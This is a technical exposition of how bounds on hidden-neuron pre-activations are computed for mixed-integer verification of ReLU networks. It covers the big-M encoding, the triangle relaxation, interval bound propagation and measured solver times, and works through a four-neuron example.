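# Computing bounds on hidden neurons for mixed-integer verification of neural networks, and the role of CROWN

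## The verification problem and its mixed-integer encoding

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that aims to prove that a trained neural network behaves as specified for every input in a given set. The set is usually infinite, so testing individual inputs cannot prove this. Much of the field deals with networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides its input space into flat-sided regions and acts as a linear function on each. This makes it possible to analyze the network with linear and integer programming. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) surveys the use of these methods for training, verifying and shrinking ReLU networks.

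One standard way to verify a neural network is to translate it into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solve it with a general-purpose solver. The translation is exact, but it requires a lower and an upper bound on the number each hidden neuron receives, and these bounds must be computed first. Methods for computing them range from a handful of multiplications per neuron to a separate optimisation problem per neuron. CROWN, which bounds each ReLU by two straight lines and substitutes these backwards to the network's input, needs an amount of computation between these two. CROWN matters in current practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, builds on CROWN and, on smaller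 networks, solves a MILP with bounds from a tuned version of it.

### Proving a property over a box of inputs

The verification problem is to prove that a network f maps every input x in a set X of allowed inputs to an output f(x) in a set Y of acceptable outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the early methods, uses this formulation.

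The most common instance is local robustness. A network is locally robust around an image it classifies correctly if it gives the same label to every image obtained by changing each pixel by at most ε. These images form a box around the original. For a 28 by 28 grey-scale image, the box has 784 dimensions and 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, so even its corners are too numerous to check one by one.

Deliberate attacks do better than random sampling, but they also miss some misclassified inputs. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured how often this happens in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. On a classifier of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.4, a strong gradient-based attack found a misclassified input for 39.22% of the test images. Their MILP settled every image and showed that such an input existed for 48.98%, so the attack missed almost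 a tenth of the test images.

Robustness can be checked by solving a maximisation problem. For the correct class i and some other class j, one maximises the output for j minus the output for i over the box. If the maximum is negative for every j, no image in the box gets a wrong label. Many classifiers end in a softmax, a nonlinear function that converts scores to probabilities. Fang and Serra (2026) point out in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* that softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so one can drop it and compare the raw scores. Other output conditions also reduce to a single number. If the outputs must satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Liu and colleagues append a few layers that compute the largest violation, and the property holds when this new output never exceeds zero. Verification can therefore be treated, without loss of generality, as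 checking whether one number stays below a threshold over a box.

### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier can report that the property holds, that the property fails, or that the result is unknown. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

Incomplete verifiers save time by checking a superset of the outputs the network can produce. If every output in the superset is acceptable, the proof holds. If any is unacceptable, the verifier returns "unknown", because the network may be unable to produce that output. Complete verifiers use the exact set of outputs. The MILP approach is complete if the program encodes the network correctly.

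Complete verification takes a lot of computation, and probably has to. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with two layers and a single output, for any input set that contains an open region, such as a box. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves all such problems in polynomial time. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the complementary problem, finding an input that leads to a specified kind of output, is NP-hard even for networks with one layer and one output.

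Under a time limit, every complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one, because it leaves some questions undecided. How many depends heavily on the network. The 2026 competition included a benchmark drawn from six image classifiers trained to be verifiable. Ladner and colleagues report that its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about them, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Of these, 2,994 (5%) timed out, and the share reached 14.33% on the worst of the six networks. Networks trained without verification in mind are much harder. In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) gave the same tool 2,000 seconds per image on a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs. It verified 40% of the images, attacks showed that about 10% were not robust, and half remained undecided. The number of neurons is evidently a poor guide to difficulty,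 since another network had 107,496 ReLUs but was trained to be easy to verify (and was only 29% accurate), and the tool decided every image in two seconds per image.

### From layers to a mixed-integer program

A feedforward network computes its output layer by layer. With a⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input, hidden layer k computes

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾ a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾,  a⁽ᵏ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ᵏ⁾) = max(0, z⁽ᵏ⁾),

where the matrix W⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the weights, the vector b⁽ᵏ⁾ holds the biases, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The entries of z⁽ᵏ⁾ are the pre-activations, the numbers that the neurons receive. The entries of a⁽ᵏ⁾ are the post-activations, the numbers that they pass on. Training has fixed the weights and biases, so in verification only the input varies, and with it all the z's and a's.

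The first equation is linear and can go into an optimisation model unchanged. The second is nonlinear because of its kink at zero, so the model uses integer variables to encode it.

A linear program (LP) maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and solvers handle large ones quickly. A MILP also requires certain variables to be integers; here they are binary, 0 or 1. Letting each binary variable take any value from 0 to 1 turns the MILP into an ordinary linear program, called the LP relaxation. The relaxation admits every solution of the MILP and usually some spurious ones, so its maximum is at least as high as the true one. If even the relaxed maximum is below the threshold, the property holds and verification is finished.

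Otherwise the solver uses branch and bound. It picks a binary variable, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and 1 in another, and solves the relaxation of each copy. It discards a copy if its relaxed maximum is already below the threshold or its constraints contradict each other, and splits the remaining copies again. The bound from the first relaxation, before any split, is called the root bound. Splitting on all n binary variables would produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The solver usually discards most of them in bulk, and how early it can do so depends largely on how tight the neurons' bounds are.

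### One ReLU, one binary variable

Take a single neuron with pre-activation z and post-activation a = max(0, z), and suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u for every allowed input. Introduce a binary variable δ, meant to be 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and impose

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·δ
- a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

This is called the big-M encoding, after the letter M that textbooks use for a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. Tjeng and colleagues used it in this form, and it is still in everyday use. For example, *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) uses it to verify neural controllers, and *DCEmbed* (2026) uses it as a baseline for optimising over trained networks.

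To see that it reproduces the ReLU, try both values of δ.

When δ = 0, the third constraint becomes a ≤ 0, which together with a ≥ 0 gives a = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, which is correct for a neuron that is off. The fourth becomes z ≥ l, which holds for any valid lower bound l.

When δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z gives a = z. The first constraint then requires z ≥ 0, which is correct for a neuron that is on. The third becomes a ≤ u, which already holds if u is a valid upper bound.

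So every solution of the constraints satisfies a = max(0, z). Conversely, for any z between l and u, setting a = max(0, z) satisfies all four constraints, with δ = 0 if z is negative, δ = 1 if z is positive, and either value if z is zero. Gokavarapu (2025) proves both directions formally in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* and concludes that encoding each ReLU this way and adding the linear equations between layers gives a MILP that describes the whole network exactly, provided all the bounds are valid over the input region.

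Some solvers accept the statement "if δ = 0 then a ≤ 0" directly as an indicator constraint, so the user doesn't have to supply u and l. Fang and Serra point out that these bounds must still be calculated, but by the solver instead of the user.

### What an invalid bound does

The neuron's lower and upper bounds appear in the constraints that are meant to be non-binding. If either bound is wrong, those constraints exclude values that the network can actually produce.

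Suppose a neuron has pre-activation z = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so z ranges from −2 to 2. Suppose also that a faulty program supplies the upper bound u = 0.5 instead of 2, and that the claim to check is that the neuron's output a stays below 1. The claim is false, since the input (1, 1) gives a = 2. However, the MILP excludes this input. With δ = 1, the constraints require both a = z = 2 and a ≤ 0.5, and with δ = 0, they require both a = 0 and a ≥ z = 2. The MILP also excludes every other input with x₁ + x₂ above 0.5, and the excluded inputs make up 28% of the input square. Over the remaining inputs, the largest value of a is 0.5. The solver correctly reports this maximum, and the user takes it as proof of the false claim.

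A wrong lower bound is harder to notice. With l = −0.5, the case δ = 0 requires z ≥ −0.5, so the encoding excludes every input for which z is smaller. The neuron outputs zero on those inputs, so its own output range still looks correct. But the encoding also loses what the other neurons do on those inputs, which may include the only counterexample.

Looser bounds, such as u = 100, would keep the encoding exact, and in exact arithmetic they could not yield a false proof. A method for computing bounds may therefore overestimate a neuron's range, but it must never exclude a value the neuron can take. Loose bounds do weaken the relaxation, and very large coefficients cause numerical problems.

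Verifiers do return wrong answers, for this and other reasons. The 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. Ladner and colleagues still record at least one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. These counts do not separate false proofs from failed attempts to produce a counterexample.

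False proofs are also hard to catch. The usual check is to compare tools, but this fails when one tool claims a proof and no other finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with test problems that have counterexamples planted in advance, so any claimed proof is known to be wrong. Valid formulas for the bounds are not enough for soundness, because solvers compute with rounded numbers and, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes, may rely on heuristics that break the guarantee.

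### Stable and unstable neurons

Only some ReLUs need a binary variable. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on for every allowed input and a = z. If u ≤ 0, it is off for every allowed input and a = 0. In both cases the neuron is called stable, and one linear equation replaces the four inequalities and the binary variable. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable and keeps its binary variable.

Whether a neuron is stable depends on the box and the computed bounds as well as on the neuron itself. A larger ε can widen the range of z, so a neuron that is stable for a small perturbation can become unstable for a larger one. More importantly, a neuron may never switch within the box and still count as unstable, because its computed interval is wider than the true one and straddles zero. The solver then has an extra binary variable to branch on, which a tight enough bound would have removed.

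Validity matters just as much for stable neurons. If a faulty bound gives u ≤ 0 for a neuron that is sometimes active, the program sets that neuron's output to zero even on inputs where the network produces a positive value. The program still allows those inputs but assigns them the wrong output.

### A network with four hidden neurons

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden layers of two neurons:

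- z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, with a₁ = ReLU(z₁) and a₂ = ReLU(z₂)
- z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3 and z₄ = a₁ + a₂ − 2.5, with a₃ = ReLU(z₃) and a₄ = ReLU(z₄)
- output y = a₃ + a₄

The claim to prove is that y stays below 1 over the whole square of inputs.

It is true, as a short case analysis shows. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, then a₁ + a₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one of them is positive, the sum equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, the sum is 0. So a₁ + a₂ ranges from 0 to 2, z₃ from −3 to −1, and z₄ from −2.5 to −0.5. Since z₃ and z₄ are always negative, both neurons in the second layer always output 0, and y is 0 everywhere. Four cases are easy to check, but the number of cases can double with each additional neuron.

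A verifier would write the problem as a MILP. The first layer needs bounds on z₁ and z₂, and these are easy: both range over exactly [−2, 2], with the extremes at corners of the square. (For a first layer over a box, simple interval arithmetic always gives the best possible bounds, as Tjeng and colleagues observe, because the inputs vary independently of one another.) The program is then to maximise y = a₃ + a₄ subject to

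- −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂
- a₁ ≥ 0, a₁ ≥ z₁, a₁ ≤ 2δ₁, a₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − δ₁)
- a₂ ≥ 0, a₂ ≥ z₂, a₂ ≤ 2δ₂, a₂ ≤ z₂ + 2(1 − δ₂)
- z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3, z₄ = a₁ + a₂ − 2.5
- a₃ ≥ 0, a₃ ≥ z₃, a₃ ≤ u₃δ₃, a₃ ≤ z₃ − l₃(1 − δ₃)
- a₄ ≥ 0, a₄ ≥ z₄, a₄ ≤ u₄δ₄, a₄ ≤ z₄ − l₄(1 − δ₄)
- δ₁, δ₂, δ₃, δ₄ each 0 or 1

If the maximum is below 1, the claim holds. Alternatively, one can add the constraint y ≥ 1 and check whether any solution remains. If none does, there is no counterexample.

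The bounds l₃, u₃, l₄ and u₄ still have to be computed, and their values depend on the method used. Any l₃ ≤ −3 and u₃ ≥ −1 are valid, as are any l₄ ≤ −2.5 and u₄ ≥ −0.5. If the computed bounds satisfy u₃ ≤ 0 and u₄ ≤ 0, both neurons are stable, so a₃ = a₄ = 0 and the claim follows without any search. If both upper bounds are positive, the program keeps two more binary variables, and its relaxation may allow y to be larger than any value the network can produce.

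### Each layer's bounds depend on the layers before it

Finding u₃ requires the largest value of z₃, which depends on z₁ and z₂ through a₁ and a₂. The direct method is to maximise z₃ subject to the encoding of the first layer, but this is itself a MILP, and writing it down requires bounds on z₁ and z₂. In a deeper network, encoding each layer requires bounds on its neurons, and computing those bounds requires an encoding, or at least some description, of all the layers before it.

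Each layer's bounds depend on those of the layer before it, back to the input. Fang and Serra stress that pre-activation bounds exist only if the inputs are themselves bounded, which the box guarantees. Because a feedforward network has no loops, the bounds can always be computed one layer at a time, starting from the input. Computing the tightest bounds requires solving two optimisation problems for each neuron, a minimum and a maximum. In the later layers, each of these is about as hard as the verification problem that the bounds were meant to make easier, so practical methods compute looser bounds.

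A loose bound in one layer tends to loosen the bounds in all later layers, and an invalid bound can make them invalid too. For example, with the faulty u = 0.5 from above, a later neuron that copies a₁ would receive an upper bound of 0.5, although its true maximum is 2.

The intervals [−2, 2] for z₁ and z₂ are each exact, but they do not capture the dependence between the two neurons. Only the input (1, 1) gives z₁ = 2, and only (1, −1) gives z₂ = 2, so the two neurons never reach their maxima together. Liao and colleagues make the same point with a similar small network. The upper bound that a method finds for z₃ depends on how fully it accounts, at the second layer, for the relationship between a₁ and a₂ that comes from their shared inputs x₁ and x₂.

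## Why tighter bounds shrink the mixed-integer search

Tighter bounds help a MILP solver by removing binary variables, strengthening the LP relaxation, and tightening the bounds of later layers. The four-neuron network shows all three effects. Its second-layer pre-activations z₃ and z₄ have true maxima of −1 and −0.5. Suppose one method computes the intervals [−3, 1] for z₃ and [−2.5, 1.5] for z₄, and another finds the same lower bounds but upper bounds of 0 and 0.5. Both methods' intervals are valid but inexact. To prove that y stays below 1, the solver has to branch if it uses the looser intervals, but needs only one linear program if it uses the tighter ones.

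### Fewer binary variables

Under the looser bounds, z₃ and z₄ can each be positive or negative, so the program has four binary variables. The tighter bounds give u₃ = 0, so neuron 3 is stable with its output fixed at a₃ = 0, and three binary variables remain.

Removing a binary variable halves the maximum number of cases, here from 16 to 8. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a paper on tightening bounds during the search, gives the reduction as a factor of 2ᵏ when k neurons become stable.

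The number of unstable neurons is only an upper limit on the number of binary variables needed. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows that some unstable neurons in the last hidden layer don't need one. Suppose the output were y = a₃ − a₄. Maximising y makes a₄ as small as the constraints a₄ ≥ 0 and a₄ ≥ z₄ allow, which is exactly max(0, z₄), so neuron 4 would not need a binary variable. In the actual network, both output weights are positive, so both neurons need binary variables if they are unstable. Xu and colleagues put the saving at about half of the last layer's binary variables, and prove that earlier layers allow no such saving unless P = NP. The new encoding cut verification time by up to 34.4% compared with the standard one.

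### The triangle relaxation

For a neuron that stays unstable, the bounds determine how much the LP relaxation overestimates its output. Neuron 1, for example, has bounds −2 and 2. If z₁ = 0 and δ₁ = 0.5, which the relaxation allows, the constraints a₁ ≤ 2δ₁ and a₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − δ₁) both become a₁ ≤ 1. The relaxed neuron can therefore output 1, although the real one outputs 0.

To find everything the relaxation allows, eliminate δ. The two constraints that contain it are a ≤ u·δ and a ≤ z − l·(1 − δ). The first requires δ ≥ a/u. The second requires δ ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l). A suitable δ exists only if the first limit is no larger than the second, and rearranging a/u ≤ (z − l − a)/(−l) gives

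a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, it encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), known as the triangle relaxation. All three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so any convex region that contains the graph contains the whole triangle, and no linear relaxation that uses only the neuron's own two bounds can be tighter. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a relaxation can be tighter if it also accounts for how z depends on the previous layer.

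The triangle has a base of length −l and a height of u, so its area is −l·u/2. The overestimate at a given z is the vertical distance from the ReLU to the sloping upper edge. It grows as z rises from l to 0 and shrinks again from 0 to u, so it is largest at z = 0, where it equals

−l·u/(u − l).

For neuron 1 this is 4/4 = 1. The largest gap is always smaller than both u and −l, and it depends most on whichever of them is closer to zero, so tightening the bound farther from zero achieves little when the interval is lopsided. For the interval [−3, 1] the gap is 0.75. Halving the lower bound to −1.5 reduces it to 0.6, while halving the upper bound to 0.5 reduces it to 0.43.

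### The root bound on the example

The first layer is the same under both pairs of bounds. Its triangles give a₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 and a₂ ≤ (z₂ + 2)/2. Adding these, and using z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, gives

a₁ + a₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The true maximum is 2, so the relaxation overestimates the sum by 1, even though the bounds on z₁ and z₂ are exact. When the sum reaches 3, z₃ = 0 and z₄ = 0.5.

With the looser bounds, the second layer's triangles allow

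- a₃ ≤ (z₃ + 3)/4 = 0.75
- a₄ ≤ 1.5(z₄ + 2.5)/4 = 1.125

and the root bound on y is 1.875. This is above 1, so the solver must branch. With the tighter bounds, a₃ = 0 and a₄ ≤ 0.5(z₄ + 2.5)/3 = 0.5. The root bound is 0.5, which proves the claim without any branching.

Neither improvement is enough alone. Making neuron 3 stable but leaving u₄ at 1.5 gives a root bound of 1.125. Lowering u₄ to 0.5 but leaving u₃ at 1 gives 1.25.

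With the looser bounds, the proof takes five linear programs instead of one, even if the solver splits first on δ₄, the best choice. Setting δ₄ to 0 forces z₄ ≤ 0, so a₁ + a₂ is at most 2.5 and a₃ is at most 0.625, and the solver can discard that copy. Setting δ₄ to 1 forces a₄ = z₄ ≤ 0.5, but a₃ can still reach 0.75, for a total of 1.25. Splitting this copy on δ₃ lowers the maximum to 0.5 in both halves. If the solver splits on δ₃ first, it needs seven linear programs. If it starts with δ₁, the two copies have relaxed maxima of 1.25 and 1.875, and it can discard neither.

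### From one layer to the next

Suppose the network had one more neuron, with pre-activation z₅ = y − 1. Under the looser bounds, a₃ can be as large as 1 and a₄ as large as 1.5, so simple interval arithmetic gives z₅ a range of −1 to 1.5, and the neuron is unstable. Under the tighter bounds, the range is −1 to −0.5, so the neuron is always off. Tightening the bounds in the second layer therefore removes a binary variable from the third layer.

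In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) computed bounds for a network with ten hidden layers. The bounds from interval arithmetic grew exponentially with depth. Tightening them with linear programs made the last layer's coefficients smaller by about two orders of magnitude, although some exponential growth remained.

### Measured effects on solving time

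In the best-known measurements, from the late 2010s, Tjeng and colleagues took a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to be robust to pixel changes of up to 0.1, and removed one feature of their verifier at a time. With every feature enabled, the solver on average took 0.08 seconds per image, excluding the time to compute the bounds, and explored 1.91 nodes (subproblems in the search). For more than 95% of the images it explored none, because the bounds were tight enough to answer the verification question without branching.

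One ablation computed the bounds over all possible images instead of the small box around the image being verified, and imposed the box only afterwards. These bounds were valid but much looser. Mean solving time rose to 56.47 seconds and the mean number of search nodes to 649.63.

Another ablation kept the small box but replaced each neuron's bounds l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. Several earlier verifiers had used such symmetric constants. On the small network, this would widen the tighter interval for z₄ from [−2.5, 0.5] to [−2.5, 2.5]. The limit on a₄ at z₄ = 0.5 would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, and the root bound would no longer prove the claim. On the digit classifier, mean solving time rose to 133.03 seconds and the mean number of nodes to 1,279, and the verifier timed out on 3% of the images. The time spent computing bounds also rose from 3.44 to 4,465 seconds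 per image, presumably because the verifier used the same weakened constraints in the linear programs that bound the later layers.

Newer measurements on other problems show a smaller effect. Plate and colleagues trained 1,080 networks, with ordinary ReLUs or a capped variant, to imitate standard two-variable test functions, then used the solver Gurobi to minimise each network's output. Compared with interval arithmetic, bounds tightened by linear programs were 54% as wide on average, and the share of stable neurons was 5.5 percentage points higher. On the problems solved with both sets of bounds, the tighter bounds cut solving time to 57% of that with interval arithmetic. But the number of problems solved within 300 seconds rose only from 911 to 912.

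They also tried a method that makes the coefficients smaller without tightening the relaxation. It multiplies a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant c and divides its outgoing weights by c, which leaves the network's function unchanged. With well-chosen constants, the intervals shrank to 39% of their former width, a larger reduction than linear programs had achieved, but solving time fell only to 94% of its previous value. The speedup was small because rescaling multiplies z, a, l and u by the same constant, so each triangle becomes a scaled copy of the old one, the root bound stays the same and no neuron becomes stable. The relaxation tightens only when an interval narrows relative to the neuron's true range. Smaller coefficients can still help with rounding errors.

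### Counting unstable neurons

Tjeng and colleagues also compared networks. Two of their digit classifiers had the same architecture but were trained differently. One had about 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify, including the time to compute bounds. The other had about 546 and took 136 seconds. The table gives the averages for all five classifiers they tested with pixel changes of up to 0.1. "Labels eliminated" counts the labels that the bounds alone ruled out, so the solver did not have to consider them.

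| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels eliminated | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Minimises a bound on the worst-case loss, from linear programming | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.5 |
| Small convolutional | On adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.7 |
| Large convolutional | Minimises a bound on the worst-case loss, from linear programming | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.3 |
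| Two layers of 200 | On adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500 | Minimises a bound on the worst-case loss, from semidefinite programming | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.4 |

The number of unstable neurons predicts verification time better than the total number of neurons, but not reliably. The large convolutional network and the network with a single layer of 500 neurons each had about 300 unstable neurons, but the single-layer network took almost seven times as long, and its bounds had not eliminated any labels. The comparison of the two small convolutional networks is also confounded, since the slower one had more labels left to check.

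### Training networks to have stable neurons

Training networks to have fewer unstable neurons can also speed up verification. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) added a penalty of −tanh(1 + l·u) for each neuron to the training objective. The product l·u is positive when both bounds have the same sign and negative when the neuron is unstable, so lowering the penalty pushes neurons towards stability. For an unstable neuron, −l·u is also twice the area of its triangle relaxation. The bounds came from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training. It overestimates the number of unstable neurons, so the penalty applies to every neuron that is truly unstable.

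On digit classifiers, this made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A heavier penalty left 16% as many unstable neurons and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where verification became 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the share of images proved robust within 120 seconds rose from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 50.69% to 40.45%.

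A network trained this way can lose its advantage when the box grows. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, did without bounds during training. Their method searches for a nearby input on which the neurons behave most differently from the original, and penalises the difference. They trained networks for pixel changes of up to 0.3 and checked them with α,β-CROWN, allowing 120 seconds per image. These are the results for their largest digit classifier:

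| Largest pixel change | Stable neurons, Xiao's penalty | Stable neurons, consistency penalty | Images verified, Xiao's penalty | Images verified, consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 92.1% | 86.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 68.7% | 1.5% | 46.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the last row, the verifier proves nothing even though more than half of the neurons are stable. In a large network, the remaining unstable neurons are enough to exhaust the time limit.

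More recently, Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, targets the MILP directly by testing training penalties on the width of the bounds, the number of unstable neurons, and the gap between the network's output and its LP relaxation at the training points. The networks stand in for complicated functions inside larger optimisation problems, so the task is to optimise over them rather than to verify a classifier. Solving times fell by up to four orders of magnitude compared with networks trained without any penalty, at similar accuracy.

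Part of such a gain may be possible without a specialised penalty. Plate and colleagues used only the common ℓ₁ penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. The strongest setting cut solving time to 2.8% of its unpenalised level and raised the share of stable neurons by 38 percentage points. It also made the networks less accurate, especially on the most irregular function. The penalised networks had fewer than a third as many linear regions, so they were also simpler functions. Faster solving after training is therefore weak evidence of how much tighter bounds would help on a network that is already fixed.

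### Why tighter bounds do not always save time

Adding valid tighter bounds to a program cannot raise its root bound, but it may not speed up the solver and sometimes slows it down.

Solvers tighten bounds themselves. Before the search starts, a phase called presolve simplifies the program, partly by passing bounds through one constraint at a time. Suppose the user supplies u₃ = 100. Since a₁ and a₂ are each at most 2, the solver can derive from z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 3 that z₃ is at most 1, and replace the 100 with 1. Supplying 1 from the start would therefore gain nothing. But this kind of presolve cannot reach u₃ = 0, which requires combining several constraints, so bounds that tight are worth supplying.

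Solvers also update bounds during the search, so splitting on δ₁ first can help in the example after all. Setting δ₁ = 0 makes a₁ = 0, so z₃ is at most −1 and z₄ at most −0.5. Both neurons are then stable and y is 0, so a solver that detects this discards the copy at once. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a specialised verifier built around this step. It recomputes bounds at every node and drops each ReLU that has become stable. Initial bounds matter less the more a solver tightens them during the search.

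Run times also vary for reasons unrelated to the quality of the bounds. A relaxation often has several equally good solutions, and a small change to a coefficient, or even to the order of the constraints, can change which one the solver finds. That can change which variable it branches on, and so the rest of the search. In the example, the choice between δ₄ and δ₃ determined whether the search took five linear programs or seven. In a large search, an unlucky early choice can add more time than slightly better bounds save.

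*Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) compared bounds from CROWN and its tuned version, α-CROWN, on 85 digit-classification problems. The α-CROWN bounds left an average of 269 unstable neurons instead of 302, but the solver settled 61 problems with them and 62 with the CROWN bounds. A difference of one problem is no evidence that either set of bounds is better.

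The choice of solver can matter more than that. On the 4,804-ReLU classifier, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took 3.5 seconds per image with Gurobi, 18.9 with the open-source solver Cbc, and 35.8 with GLPK, which is also open-source. With GLPK, it also timed out on almost 4% of the images.

Tighter neuron bounds help only with the part of the problem that comes from the network. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, studied networks trained to imitate a conventional controller. Finding the largest imitation error required encoding the conventional controller in the same program. For this task, replacing interval arithmetic with exact bounds on the network's neurons reduced mean solving time only from 1,238 to 885 seconds. In another task, the program consisted mostly of the network, repeated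 over four time steps. The same change reduced the time from 996 seconds to 5.7, but computing the exact bounds took 1,126 seconds.

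## Bounds from pushing sets forward through the network

Interval arithmetic, the simplest reachability method, gives the looser of the two pairs of bounds above, [−3, 1] for z₃ and [−2.5, 1.5] for z₄. Reachability methods carry a set through the network one layer at a time. The set starts as the box of allowed inputs, and after every step it must contain every combination of values that the neurons can take. The smallest and largest values of a pre-activation within the set are valid bounds for the MILP.

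Each hidden layer has two steps. The affine step multiplies by the weights and adds the biases, which only stretches, rotates, flattens or shifts the set. The ReLU step is harder because it folds the set wherever a pre-activation crosses zero, usually into a shape that the method can't store. The method then covers the folded set with a larger one that it can store. The extra points loosen the bounds, but the bounds stay valid.

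In the four-neuron network, z₃ = s − 3 and z₄ = s − 2.5 depend only on the sum s = a₁ + a₂. The first affine step turns the input square into a diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2) in the plane of z₁ and z₂. The ReLUs map this diamond onto a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the plane of a₁ and a₂, where s ranges from 0 to 2. Reachability methods differ in how much of the plane outside this triangle they include.

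### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses boxes, so it stores just two numbers per neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r, which is half its width. If the vectors μ and r describe the values entering a layer, its pre-activations have

centre μ′ = Wμ + b and radius r′ = |W| r,

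where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. For the ReLU step, one applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval, which is correct because the function never decreases. The affine step needs two matrix multiplications, where working with the endpoints directly would need four. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

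These bounds are exact on the first layer. A weighted sum of the inputs is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. The sum is then μ′ + r′, and that point is a corner of the box, so it is an allowed input. For z₁ = x₁ + x₂, the centre is 0 and the radius is 1 + 1 = 2, and the input (1, 1) gives z₁ = 2.

The same argument fails at the second layer. Both a₁ and a₂ lie in [0, 2], with centre 1 and radius 1, so s has centre 2, radius 2 and interval [0, 4]. However, s equals 4 only at the corner (2, 2) of the box around the triangle, which no input produces. The resulting intervals are [−3, 1] for z₃ and [−2.5, 1.5] for z₄. Both neurons count as unstable, although neither ever switches on, and the bound on the output is y ≤ 1 + 1.5 = 2.5.

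### Why intervals widen with depth

Interval arithmetic would give loose bounds here even without the ReLUs. In that case s would be z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which ranges from −2 to 2, but interval arithmetic would give [−4, 4]. The two x₂ terms cancel in the sum, but the interval formula adds their absolute values. For two linear layers in a row, the true radius is |W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾| r, while interval arithmetic gives |W⁽²⁾| |W⁽¹⁾| r, which is never smaller.

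The excess compounds from layer to layer. Suppose ten linear layers all had the weights of the example's first layer. Two such layers together double each input, so after ten layers the true radius is 2⁵ = 32. The interval radius doubles at every layer and reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024. ReLUs and biases change these numbers, but the cause of the growth is the same.

When no ReLU separates two linear steps, multiplying their matrices before computing bounds can avoid the loss. Gowal and colleagues merge the last layer with the property to be proved in this way. They then bound the difference between two class scores directly, which gives a tighter bound than subtracting one score's interval from the other's.

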